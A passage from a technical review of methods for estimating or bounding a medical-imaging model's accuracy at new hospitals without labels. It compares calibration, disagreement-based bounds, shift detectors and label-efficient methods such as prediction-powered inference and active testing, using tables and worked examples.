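CM-ATC and CM-DoC build on *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2022). A model that has seen few examples of a disease tends to mistake ill patients for healthy ones more often than the reverse, and is then overconfident when it predicts the common class and underconfident when it predicts the rare one.

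A single correction for all classes can leave both errors in place because they can cancel out in the source data. They may no longer cancel out at a hospital with a different mix of predictions, as in the first calibration example.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues fit a separate temperature, offset or threshold for each predicted class, so that confidence matches accuracy within every class of source predictions. They tested this on a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types, using one collection of images for training and six target collections from other institutions. Class-specific thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 7.1 to 5.8 points. This 18% improvement, which is reported in the abstract, was not statistically significant with only six target collections.

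### MOVAL

In October 2026, several of the same researchers published a larger version of this work, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. It presents MOVAL, a free software tool that extends class-specific calibration. MOVAL uses other confidence scores besides the highest class probability, such as entropy and an "energy" score based on the size of the raw outputs. It also averages the results of three calibrated estimators. When estimating a measure such as sensitivity, it fits the corrections to that measure instead of to accuracy.

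The researchers tested MOVAL on six tasks. Three were classification tasks, two on everyday photographs and one on the skin lesions, now with seven target collections. In the other three, the model outlined structures in MRI scans of the heart, prostate and brain.

The paper's 6,572 test settings include repeats for different measures, training methods and amounts of source data. Of the 449 distinct shifts, 421 are artificial distortions such as blur, noise or rotation, and only 28 involve a real change of site or scanner.

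The paper also gives two figures for how much MOVAL reduced the error in estimated accuracy on classification tasks, both compared with ATC after temperature scaling. The discussion reports a 36% reduction, from 4.9 to 3.1 points, averaged over all three tasks, two of which involve only distorted photographs. The introduction reports 43% for "real-world classification tasks", which matches the result for skin lesions alone, where the error fell from 6.9 to 3.9 points. Plain ATC with the energy score is a simpler change that achieved much of the improvement on skin lesions, with an error of 4.9 points.

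The next table covers the 28 real shifts and, for comparison, gives MOVAL's error on artificially distorted scans. The Dice score measures how well two outlines match. It is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. All errors are in percentage points.

| Target data | Measure | ATC | MOVAL | MOVAL, distorted scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 7 collections | Accuracy | 8.3 | 3.9 | – |
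| Skin lesions, 7 collections | Sensitivity | 24.9 | 23.0 | – |
| Heart, 4 sites | Dice | 7.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Prostate, 5 datasets | Dice | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Brain lesions, 12 scanners | Dice | 40.5 | 25.5 | 2.1 |

MOVAL's estimates for the heart and the prostate were good at real sites. For brain lesions left by strokes, they were off by an average of 25.5 points when the scanner changed, compared with about 2 points in tests with artificial distortions. The paper's headline error for three-dimensional scans, 7.7 points, is the average of the four prostate and brain figures in the table and is not close to any of them.

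Calibrating MOVAL on nine source brain scans instead of one reduced its error on distorted scans from 13.5 points to 0.5, but did not help on scans from the 12 real scanners, where the error was about 26 points either way. Checking only the accuracy estimates would have missed this problem. Their average error on the real scanners was 0.1 points, because almost every point in a brain scan is healthy tissue.

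The error at a single site can also be larger than the skin-lesion average. The seven errors in estimated accuracy have a mean of 3.9 points and a standard deviation of 3.8. Since none can be below zero, at least one must have been above 7 points. By the same reasoning, the error for at least one brain scanner was 30 points or more.

The large errors for sensitivity may arise partly because the mix of lesions differs greatly between collections. Ordinary moles make up 67% of the source images, but 34% at one target institution and 99% at another. Some lesion types are also too rare for a fair test. One collection has only three images of basal cell carcinoma, and the collection with 99% moles has 34 melanomas among 4,365 images.

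MOVAL's estimates had large errors in the researchers' most extreme test of changed class frequencies, although they describe it as fairly robust to such changes. When the test photographs came only from the two rarest of ten classes, class-specific calibration reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27 points to 22. The researchers advise users to make sure that labelling practice and patient population match the source, and to treat estimates of PPV as only indicative if the disease is very rare or its prevalence has changed.

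### One scanner or institution at a time

An older study, *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), does report errors for single targets. It estimates accuracy with conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible classes instead of a single class. The set contains every class whose score exceeds a threshold fixed on source data. The method averages the scores within each set, then averages the results over all cases. Uncertain cases have larger sets and lower averages. For example, a model might give one image scores of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, and another 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. With a threshold of 0.3, the first set has one class and an average of 0.9, and the second has two classes and an average of 0.425. The estimated accuracy is the mean of these averages, 66%.

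The researchers tested two versions, one that sets the threshold using the source accuracy and one that uses the mean confidence on the target data. Most of the tests used a model that rates breast density on mammograms. The table gives average absolute errors over five training runs, after temperature scaling.

| Target | True accuracy, source to target | AC | DoC | ATC | Conformal, two versions |
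|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, scanner 3 | 70% to 68% | 6.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.9 and 3.8 |
| Mammograms, scanner 2 | 70% to 58% | 11.8 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 13.2 and 9.3 |
| Mammograms, scanner 4 | 70% to 51% | 17.3 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 20.1 and 14.4 |
| Mammograms, outside institution | 67% to 52% | 15.7 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 16.8 and 11.7 |
| Skin conditions, second atlas | 37% to 51% | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 and 8.7 |
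| Camelyon17, new hospital | 99% to 85% | 7.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 7.9 and 4.2 |

The conformal method was the most accurate only for the skin conditions, which the model sorted into 114 classes. Without temperature scaling, it did better relative to the other methods, but nearly all the errors were large. At the outside institution, every method was off by at least 20 points. Temperature scaling requires the model's raw outputs, and Lu, Ahmed and colleagues point out that most commercial products are unlikely to provide them.

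On real medical data from three scanners, DoC's estimates were closer together than the true accuracies. If its errors were all overestimates, its average estimates for scanners 3, 2 and 4 were about 70, 67 and 65%, while the true accuracies were 68, 58 and 51%. The estimates ranked the scanners correctly but missed most of the drop in accuracy. ATC did much better on the same scanners, but at the outside institution its error was nearly 10 points, and almost 16 with entropy as the score. Results also varied between training runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points for DoC's error at the outside institution.

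### Ranking six models for one hospital

A hospital that can't get a trustworthy estimate of a model's performance may still want to know which of several models to choose. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (August 2026), Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante ranked six foundation models by how well each detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Five were trained on medical images, and the sixth was CLIP, a general-purpose model.

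Their score comes from an earlier method called SUDO, which divides the target images into groups by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia. For each group, SUDO runs two experiments:

1. Label the whole group "healthy", add the same number of source images with pneumonia, and train a simple classifier on the mixture.
2. Label the group "pneumonia" instead, add healthy source images, and train another classifier.

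SUDO then tests both classifiers on labelled source images. If the group is almost all healthy, the classifier from step 1 will do well and the one from step 2 badly. If the group is a mixture, they will do about equally well. A model gets a high score when its groups consist mostly of one class, which means it separates ill from healthy patients.

The labelled data came from three US sources (MIMIC-CXR, NIH and CheXpert), and the target was always PadChest. When Larrea and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of each foundation model, the rank correlation between the score and the true AUC was 0.94 for all three sources. Without that training, the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.94.

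With six models, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that two neighbours in the ranking have swapped places and the rest are in the right order. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders are at least this good, so chance alone would produce such a ranking less than 1% of the time. If CLIP's last place was predictable because it had no medical training, the same result for the other five would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The three results aren't independent, since they involve the same six models, disease and target hospital.

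Ranking the models by their AUC on labelled source data did about as well as SUDO. When the target images were in ten groups, the source ranking was better in three of the six comparisons, worse in two and equal in one. SUDO had a clearer advantage when labelled source data were scarce. With 100 labelled NIH images for testing, the average correlation was 0.91 for SUDO and 0.75 for source AUC.

The test also removed a difficulty a hospital would face, a possible difference between how common pneumonia is there and in the source data. Before calculating the scores, Larrea and colleagues resampled the PadChest images to match the source data's pneumonia rate, which they could do only because they had the labels. They say the method doesn't require this step, but the reported correlations don't show how well it works without resampling.

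These results support using SUDO to narrow a list of candidate models, particularly when a hospital has few labelled images from elsewhere. But a ranking doesn't show that any of the six models is good enough to use. Even a high AUC wouldn't show how many patients with pneumonia the chosen model would miss at the hospital's own cutoff.

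## Can a site be given a guaranteed minimum or a warning?

A hospital that requires 80% accuracy could accept a model it knew to be at least 82% accurate on its patients, even without knowing the exact figure. A reliable warning that accuracy had fallen would also be useful, even without an estimate of the new accuracy. Researchers have tried to provide both guaranteed minimums and warnings from unlabelled data.

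### Bounding the error with a critic

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) proposes DIS², which trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data. If a simple critic can do both, the model could be wrong about many target cases even though it did well on the source data. A large fall in accuracy is less plausible if no simple critic can do both.

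The disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers h and h′ is the difference between two rates:

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on target data − disagreement on source data.

The proof treats the true labels as the predictions of another classifier, y*. The error rate of the model h is then its rate of disagreement with y*, so

target error = source error + (target error − source error) = source error + Δ(h, y*).

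Nobody at the new site knows y*, so DIS² uses the critic h′ instead. If Δ(h, y*) is no larger than Δ(h, h′), then

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, h′).

In the earlier clinic example, the model predicts "ill" for every patient with a certain sign. Its source error is 15%, and the sign appears in 55% of source patients and 27% of the clinic's patients. Among critics that use only the sign, the one that predicts "ill" for everyone has the largest discrepancy. Its predictions differ from the model's for all patients without the sign, who are 45% of source patients and 73% of the clinic's. The discrepancy is the difference between these, 28 points, so the model's error at the clinic is at most 15% + 28% = 43% and its accuracy is at least 57%. This minimum holds under both prevalence shift, where the model's accuracy is 81%, and covariate shift, where it is 87%, but it is too low to help a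 clinic that requires 85%.

### The assumption about the true labels

The bound holds only if the critic's discrepancy with the model is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because the critic is trained to maximise the discrepancy, whereas the true labels are not chosen to make this particular model fail.

They also restrict the critic to linear functions of the model's internal features or of its raw class scores. Without a restriction, a critic could learn to tell two hospitals' scanners apart, and then agree with the model on every source scan and disagree on every target scan. The bound would then allow an accuracy of zero.

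The argument fails if the hospitals label the same images differently. In an earlier example, the only difference between a new hospital and the source is that the new one records borderline lesions, found in 10% of scans, as tumours. Because the scans are alike, every critic disagrees with the model equally often at both hospitals, and the discrepancy is zero. If the model's error is 10% at the source, DIS² gives a maximum error of 10% at the new hospital, but the true error there is 20%.

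*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) adds a term for such differences. The term is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier could achieve. In this example it is 10 points, because no classifier can match both hospitals' labels for the borderline scans, and adding it gives the correct error of 20%. But calculating the term requires target labels, so in practice Mishra and Liu assume, like Rosenfeld and Garg, that the labelling rule is the same everywhere.

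Domain-adversarial training also undermines the bound. It uses unlabelled target data to shape the model's features so that a classifier can't tell source from target. But if a critic has a large discrepancy, source and target can be told apart by guessing "target" whenever the critic and the model disagree. With equal numbers of source and target cases, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, or 64% at the clinic. If training reduced the accuracy of all such guesses to 52%, no critic could have a discrepancy above 4 points, even if the model's error had risen by 30 points.

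### The comparison over 11 datasets

Rosenfeld and Garg compared DIS² with older methods on 11 image datasets. They set the permitted failure rate of the DIS² bound to 1%. The table covers models trained without domain-adversarial methods.

| Method | Average error | Accuracy overestimated | Average size of overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 88% of cases | 11.8 points |
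| Difference of confidences (DoC) | 10.5 points | 83% | 12.2 points |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 6.7 points | 70% | 8.4 points |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 6.9 points | 74% | 8.5 points |
| DIS², critic uses class scores | 15.0 points | 1% | 0.1 points |
| DIS², critic uses features | 28.1 points | 0% | – |

ATC's estimates were closer to the truth on average, but most were too high. The older methods' overestimates also grew as true accuracy fell, so a hospital where the model worked badly would get the most misleading figure. The DIS² bound with class scores held in 99% of cases, but it differed from the true accuracy by 15 points on average and was nearly always lower. A hospital that required a guaranteed minimum of 80% would typically need a model with about 95% accuracy.

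With domain-adversarial training, the bound from the same version of DIS² held in only 75% of cases. The bound from the version that uses features still held in all cases, with an average error of 19.2 points.

The 99% figure is weak evidence about hospitals, because most of the datasets are everyday photographs and only one, Camelyon17, includes new hospitals (two of them). FMoW's satellite images came from later years, with all the world regions pooled.

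Researchers who have target labels can sometimes confirm the assumption afterwards. Among cases with at least 500 target images, Rosenfeld and Garg confirmed it with near certainty in 26% when using class scores and 56% when using features. In the rest, the data were compatible with the assumption but didn't prove it.

### What the guarantee costs a small site

DIS² measures the discrepancy on a limited number of cases, so the full bound on the error includes a sampling term:

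√((n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target cases and δ is the permitted failure rate. The next table assumes 10,000 source images and a failure rate of 1%.

| Target images | Sampling term |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15.5 points |
| 194 (the median camera in iWildCam) | 11.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points |
| 5,000 | 3.7 points |

With 100 patients, the clinic's guaranteed minimum would fall from 57% to about 42%. In practice it would be lower still, because a site must measure the discrepancy on different cases from those it used to train the critic. If a hospital with 100 images used half of them for training, the term for the other 50 would be 22 points.

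Accepting a 5% failure rate would reduce the term for 100 images only to 12.5 points. Dropping the term reduced the average error in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests to 8.3 points, but the figure then overestimated accuracy in 24% of cases.

The formula also assumes the cases are independent. It gives a term of about 3 points for the 85,054 target patches in Camelyon17. If those patches are equivalent to only about 100 independent ones, as in the earlier calculation, the term should be about 15 points.

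### Critics that agree too often

Even if a suitable critic exists, training may not find it. The discrepancy is a difference between two counts, which don't change smoothly as the critic's weights change, so training minimises a smooth loss instead. This loss is lower when the critic agrees with the model on source data and disagrees with it on target data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with more than two classes, minimising the usual losses may not produce the largest discrepancy, so the resulting bound can be too optimistic.

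Suppose there are ten classes and one kind of image makes up 6% of the source data and 8% of the target data. A critic that disagrees with the model on these images adds 8 − 6 = 2 points to the discrepancy. But Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is lowest when the critic agrees with the model on them, so the critic that minimises the loss misses these 2 points. With ten classes, the same happens for any kind of image whose source frequency is between 56% and 100% of its target frequency. This doesn't happen with two classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour".

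Marchant and colleagues change the part of the loss that rewards disagreement to −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic gives to the model's predicted class. When they repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, the new loss produced the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 cases. For models with domain-adversarial training, the number of failed bounds fell from 13 to 6. But with either loss, the bounds still failed too often when the permitted failure rate was low.

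They also offer a proof that minimising the new loss maximises the discrepancy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough critic. The proof appears to have a gap when there are more than two classes. For the images in the example, the new loss is lowest when p is 6/(6 + 8), or 43%. If the critic spreads the other 57% evenly over the nine other classes, the model's class still has the highest probability, so the critic still agrees with the model. The support for the new loss therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

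Mishra and Liu address the opposite problem, a critic that disagrees with the model more than necessary. When source and target images look alike, the loss pushes the critic to both agree and disagree with the model on similar images. Their method, ODD, reduces the push to disagree on target images that resemble source images. In their experiments, this tightened the bounds and kept them reliable. ODD requires the further assumption that the model makes no more mistakes on such images at the target than at the source. With many classes, the critic may already agree too often on these images, so ODD could make an optimistic bound even more optimistic.

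### Margins from past sites

A vendor with labelled data from several sites can calculate a minimum without a critic. It estimates accuracy at each site without using the labels, then uses the labels to measure how far off each estimate was. At a new site, it subtracts the largest past overestimate from the new estimate. If the largest overestimate at 19 hospitals was 12 points and the estimate for the twentieth is 91%, the minimum is 79%. The vendor must measure the error at each site separately, because overestimates at some sites can cancel underestimates at others when the data is pooled.

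This works if the 20 hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drawing them at random from one population would ensure this. Each hospital then has the same chance of having the largest overestimate, so the probability that the new hospital's overestimate exceeds the other 19 is at most 1/20. The minimum is therefore correct with at least 95% probability, whatever kind of shift occurs. With k past sites, the probability is at least k/(k + 1), which is 80% for 4 sites and 99% for 99.

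The 95% applies to one new hospital. If the vendor used the same margin at ten new hospitals, the probability that it was large enough for all of them could be as low as 19/29, or 66%.

The vendor could also skip the estimator and use the lowest accuracy at the 19 hospitals as the minimum, with the same guarantee. An estimator is useful only if it usually gives a higher minimum than this.

New hospitals may not be exchangeable with past ones. Hospitals that can supply labels may be large and have many specialists, while those without labels may be small and have older scanners. Hospitals that join later may also have new equipment or different patients. Even if the hospitals are exchangeable, the 95% is an average over all kinds of hospitals, so the probability could be much lower for small rural ones.

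Rosenfeld and Garg tested a related approach on eleven datasets. They chose a margin that would make a method's estimates safe in a desired share of cases on ten of the datasets, applied it to the eleventh, and repeated this with each dataset left out in turn. The table shows how often the true error was no greater than the predicted error, with the average error in brackets.

| Method | 90% desired | 95% desired | 99% desired |
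|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 90.0% (11.7 points) | 94.4% (15.0) | 97.8% (30.9) |
| COT | 87.8% (11.5 points) | 94.4% (14.0) | 95.6% (23.2) |
| DoC | 87.8% (15.8 points) | 91.1% (20.0) | 95.6% (46.7) |

Most of the results fell short of the desired coverage. Some of the shortfalls are small enough to be chance, but at the 99% level, COT and DoC failed about four times as often as they should have. With a margin set for 95% coverage, ATC had the same average error as DIS², but its coverage was 94.4%, against 98.9% for DIS². When ATC failed, it overestimated accuracy by almost 9 points on average.

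Moving from photographs to satellite images is a bigger change than moving between hospitals that use the same model. Margins from 19 hospitals might therefore work better at a 20th hospital than these figures suggest, but this experiment did not test that.

### Detecting a shift is not detecting a loss of accuracy

A hospital can test statistically whether its data differ from the source data, but the result doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. A new scanner could change every image without changing any prediction. In the borderline-lesion example, the images are the same but accuracy is 10 points lower.

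*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) found that tests comparing the model's outputs were best at detecting a change in prevalence, while tests comparing image features were usually better at detecting a change of scanner or patient group. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, and nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%.

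They also developed a procedure to identify the kind of shift. It estimates the new prevalence, resamples the source data to match, and compares the features again. If the features no longer differ, the procedure attributes the shift to prevalence, and if they still differ, the images have changed.

This could help a hospital choose an estimator, but it can't always tell prevalence shift from covariate shift. At the clinic, the unlabelled data fit both, so it would report prevalence shift even if covariate shift was the true cause. Image data are less likely to fit both, because images have many more features.

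*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing a detected shift on labelled baseline data to find out how it affects a model. The paper distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, such as laboratory results in the wrong units. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved the estimates of current performance.

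### Tests for harmful shift

Other tests aim to raise an alarm only when accuracy has fallen. D3M, by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, uses disagreement in three steps:

1. Train the model with a final layer that represents many plausible classifiers instead of one.
2. Draw many small batches of source data. For each batch, sample a set of these classifiers and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model.
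3. Do the same with a batch from the new site, and raise an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the source batches.

The table shows how often D3M and two other tests raised an alarm at new hospitals where accuracy had fallen. Detectron, an earlier test, trains critics to disagree with the model. Unlike D3M, it needs the original training data at the new site.

| Test | Camelyon17: 10, 20 and 50 images | Heart disease: 10, 20 and 50 patients |
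|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89, 93 and 99% | 38, 25 and 69% |
| Detectron | 97, 100 and 96% | 24, 57 and 82% |
| Comparison of model outputs | 16, 38 and 87% | 13, 22 and 46% |

Ten images were often enough to detect a harmful shift on Camelyon17, but on the heart disease data D3M missed many harmful shifts, and its results varied widely between runs. Marchant and colleagues improved Detectron by changing its loss function. On a five-class version of the heart disease task, with ten patients per sample, the probability that the test ranked a sample with a harmful shift above one with no shift rose from 82% to 91%.

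The model's accuracy had fallen in every case in the table, so a test that raised an alarm at every new hospital would have scored 100%. Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on harmless change, using hospital records. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, and D3M raised few false alarms. But false alarms may be easier to avoid when data changes gradually over time than when a new hospital uses a different scanner.

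Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, designed a test for cases that arrive one at a time. They train a second model on source data to flag cases where the monitored model is likely to make a large error. The test raises an alarm if the share of flagged cases rises clearly above its source level. It limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, as long as wrongly flagged cases are no more common in use than at the source.

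The test was tried on US census data, using models trained in one state to predict incomes in others. About 2% of the alarms were false, but the test detected 48% of the harmful shifts. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been small. Still, the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that a model was working. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also guarantees a limit on false alarms, while treating quick detection as a further goal.

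*Suitability Filter* starts by assuming that the model is worse than allowed, and returns "suitable" only if the data provide enough evidence against this. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". The evidence comes from a small model that uses confidence, entropy and similar scores to predict whether each classification is right. On FMoW, the filter never returned "suitable" in about 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than 3 points lower than on the source test data.

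That result isn't guaranteed to hold at a new site. The filter's limit on wrong approvals holds only if its predicted accuracies are correct on the user's data or the user knows how far off they are. Suppose a hospital allows accuracy to fall by 5 points, the true fall is 12, and the predicted accuracy is 10 points too high. The fall then appears to be only 2 points, and collecting more unlabelled scans makes the filter more likely to return "suitable".

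## How much do a few labels from the site add?

If doctors label a random sample of a hospital's own scans, the hospital no longer has to assume anything about how it differs from the source hospitals. For a model with accuracy p, the share of correct predictions among n random cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 85% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±7 percentage points with 100 labels and ±3.5 with 400.

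The same formula can convert a label-free estimate's error into an equivalent number of labels. For each root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), the table lists how many randomly sampled cases would need labels to give the same standard error when the model's accuracy is 85%.

| Root-mean-square error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 319 |
| 3 points | 142 |
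| 5 points | 51 |
| 10 points | 13 |
| 15 points | 6 |

Most studies instead report the mean absolute error (MAE), which is about 80% of the root-mean-square error if the errors are normally distributed around zero. With that conversion, MOVAL's MAE of 3.9 points on skin lesions is similar to the error from estimating accuracy with about 53 labels, and ATC's MAE of 6.9 points on Camelyon17 is similar to the error from about 17 labels.

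Even so, 51 labels are more useful than a label-free estimate with a typical error of 5 points. Four times as many labels would halve the sampling error, but more unlabelled scans would not remove a label-free estimator's bias. The hospital can also calculate a confidence interval from its labels, but it doesn't know the size or sign of the label-free estimate's error at its own site.

The hospital could average the accuracy measured on its labels with the label-free estimate, weighting each by the number of labels it is worth. If 100 labels give 78% and a label-free estimate worth 51 labels gives 86%, the average is 81%, which is about as precise as an estimate from 151 labels. This works only if the estimator's errors at similar sites average zero, but in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the older methods overestimated accuracy in at least 70% of cases.

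The sample must also be random. If the hospital labels only scans that led to a biopsy, it measures accuracy only on suspicious cases. The same number of random labels gives a more precise estimate at a small site, because they cover a larger share of its images. For a camera with 194 photographs, labelling 100 gives an interval of ±5 points for the model's accuracy on those 194, compared with ±7 if the 100 came from a much larger set. The narrower interval does not apply to future photographs.

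### Using labels to test an assumption

A few well-chosen labels can help distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift when unlabelled data can't. At the clinic described earlier, 33% of patients with the sign the model relies on are ill under prevalence shift, compared with 82% under covariate shift.

If a doctor diagnosed 20 patients chosen at random from those with the sign, about 7 would be ill under prevalence shift and about 16 under covariate shift. If one of the two assumptions holds, a cutoff of 12 would identify it about 99% of the time. Exactly 12 ill patients would be unlikely under either assumption and would suggest that neither holds. A clinic that looked only at overall accuracy would need about 800 random labels to distinguish the assumptions as reliably, because accuracy would be 81% under prevalence shift and 87% under covariate shift.

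### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine labels with predictions without assuming that the predictions are accurate. They average the predictions over all the data, then subtract the average error on the labelled cases. For a model's accuracy, with confidence as the prediction, this gives

estimated accuracy = mean confidence on all cases − (mean confidence on labelled cases − accuracy on labelled cases).

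Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unlabelled scans on which the model's mean confidence is 86%. The hospital labels 100 other scans. On these, mean confidence is 87% and the model is right 84 times, so its confidence is 3 points too high. Subtracting this gap from 86% gives an estimated accuracy of 83% on the unlabelled scans. The labels alone would give 84%, but the labelled scans were slightly easier than average. Difference of confidences (DoC) makes a similar correction, but uses the overconfidence measured at the source hospitals.

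The correction removes the bias as long as the labelled scans are a random sample from the same hospital. Whether it also makes the estimate more precise depends on the standard error, which is

√(Var(confidence − correctness)/n + Var(confidence)/N),

where correctness is 1 or 0 for each case, n is the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. With labels alone, the standard error is √(Var(correctness)/n). When N is large, prediction-powered inference is therefore better if the gap between confidence and correctness varies less from case to case than correctness does.

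Suppose again that 75% of the hospital's cases have a confidence of 0.98 and 25% have 0.50, and that the model is right on 94.5% of the first group and half of the second. The variance is 0.139 for correctness and 0.102 for the gap between correctness and confidence. With 100 labels, using the confidences as well narrows the 95% interval from ±7.3 to ±6.3 points, the same width that 136 labels would give on their own.

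The gain depends on how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions at this hospital, so the interval would not change if the model were more overconfident by the same amount on every case. If confidence varied just as much but was unrelated to correctness, the interval would widen to ±8.4 points.

A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a weight estimated from the labelled cases. The weight should be close to zero if confidence is uninformative. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction of about R². In the example, confidence accounts for 27% of the variation in correctness (R² = 0.27), so 73 labels with predictions would give about as precise an estimate as 100 labels alone.

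### Very few labels

With very few labels, the estimated weight can be far off. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when this error makes PPI++ worse than using the labels alone. For normally distributed data, PPI++ is better only if the correlation between predictions and true values exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. For a version that estimates the weight on one half of the labels and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves, the thresholds are 0.35 and 0.14. Correctness is not normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

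The simpler version can also make an estimate look too precise, because its interval is narrower than the one from labels alone even if the predictions are useless. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, its intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than intended. Splitting the labels largely fixed this.

Ordinary confidence intervals also fail with few labels. If a model is right on all 20 labelled cases, the usual formula gives 100% ± 0, but an exact calculation shows only that accuracy is at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

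### Evaluating several models together

Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use the scores of several models at once. Their method, SSME, works as follows:

1. Give each unlabelled case a provisional label based on the models' average score. Labelled cases keep their true labels.
2. Estimate how the models' scores are distributed within each class. Use these distributions to recalculate each unlabelled case's probability of belonging to each class, and repeat.
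3. Draw labels for the unlabelled cases from the final probabilities, calculate each model's accuracy, and average over many draws.

The tests of SSME used 20, 50 or 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, with 50 random splits of the data. The table gives average absolute errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Labels alone, 20 | SSME, 20 | Labels alone, 100 | SSME, 100 |
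|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or transfer to intensive care | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Return to the emergency department | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Hospital admission | 7.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Property of a molecule | 6.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Toxic comments | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Average | 5.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

With 20 labels, SSME's average error was about a quarter of the error from using the labels alone, and less than half that of the next best method (3.4 points). But SSME hardly improved with 100 labels, which suggests that most of its remaining error is bias.

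The three hospital tasks use records from the Boston area, but the models were trained on records from the same source, so the tasks don't test a move to a new hospital. In one task, predicting returns to the emergency department, all nine models were 97.7% accurate because few patients return and the models are poor at identifying those who do. Estimating accuracy on this task is therefore little more than estimating how many patients return.

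SSME estimated the area under the precision-recall curve less accurately. This measure summarises PPV and sensitivity over all cutoffs and suits rare classes better. For the molecules, SSME's average error on it was about 21 points with 100 labels, compared with 12 for the labels alone.

Shanmugam and colleagues also used 20 labels from the whole patient population to estimate performance separately by age, sex and race. SSME's errors were 2.4 to 5.3 times smaller than those from labels alone, but the comparison favoured SSME because the labels-only method used the overall figure for any group without a labelled patient. SSME may be less accurate if a vendor treats hospitals as the groups and shares labels between them, because it applies the same relation between scores and illness to every group, and this relation can differ between hospitals.

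### Choosing which cases to label

Active testing selects the cases whose labels should be most informative, then weights the results to correct for the selection. In the example with two levels of confidence, the best 100 cases to label are 58 confident ones and 42 uncertain ones, although only 25% of the hospital's cases are uncertain. Weighting the accuracy in each group by the group's true share of cases gives an interval of ±5.8 points, the same as labeling 158 randomly chosen cases would give. Without the weights, the estimate would typically be 76% instead of 83%.

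Labeling 90 uncertain cases and 10 confident ones would be worse than labeling 100 at random. The interval would be ±11 points, because only 10 labels would represent the confident cases, which make up three-quarters of the hospital's total. Those 10 labels could easily miss confident mistakes.

Active testing usually uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict where the tested model will be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) found that random sampling beat the standard weighted method on two image collections, probably because the surrogate predicted the errors poorly. The weights keep the estimate unbiased, but a poor surrogate makes it less precise. Another method fills in the missing labels with the surrogate's predictions. It sometimes did best with very few labels, but it is biased whenever the surrogate is wrong.

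Their own method combines active testing with prediction-powered inference. It uses an outside model such as CLIP to predict the tested model's loss on each case, and concentrates labels where that prediction is likely to be inaccurate. With up to 500 labels, its estimates were usually more accurate than those from random sampling and the older active methods. But none of the tests involved a new site, and on images the researchers estimated a loss based on the model's probabilities rather than estimating its accuracy.

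The method also provides a confidence interval. A hospital has only a single run, and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier work on active testing gave users no way to judge the error of a single run.

In tests by Shanmugam and colleagues, active testing had an average error of about 6 points with either 20 or 100 labels, while the error with randomly chosen labels fell from 5.9 to 2.3 points. A correctly weighted active testing estimate should also improve with more labels, so their implementation may be part of the reason it didn't.

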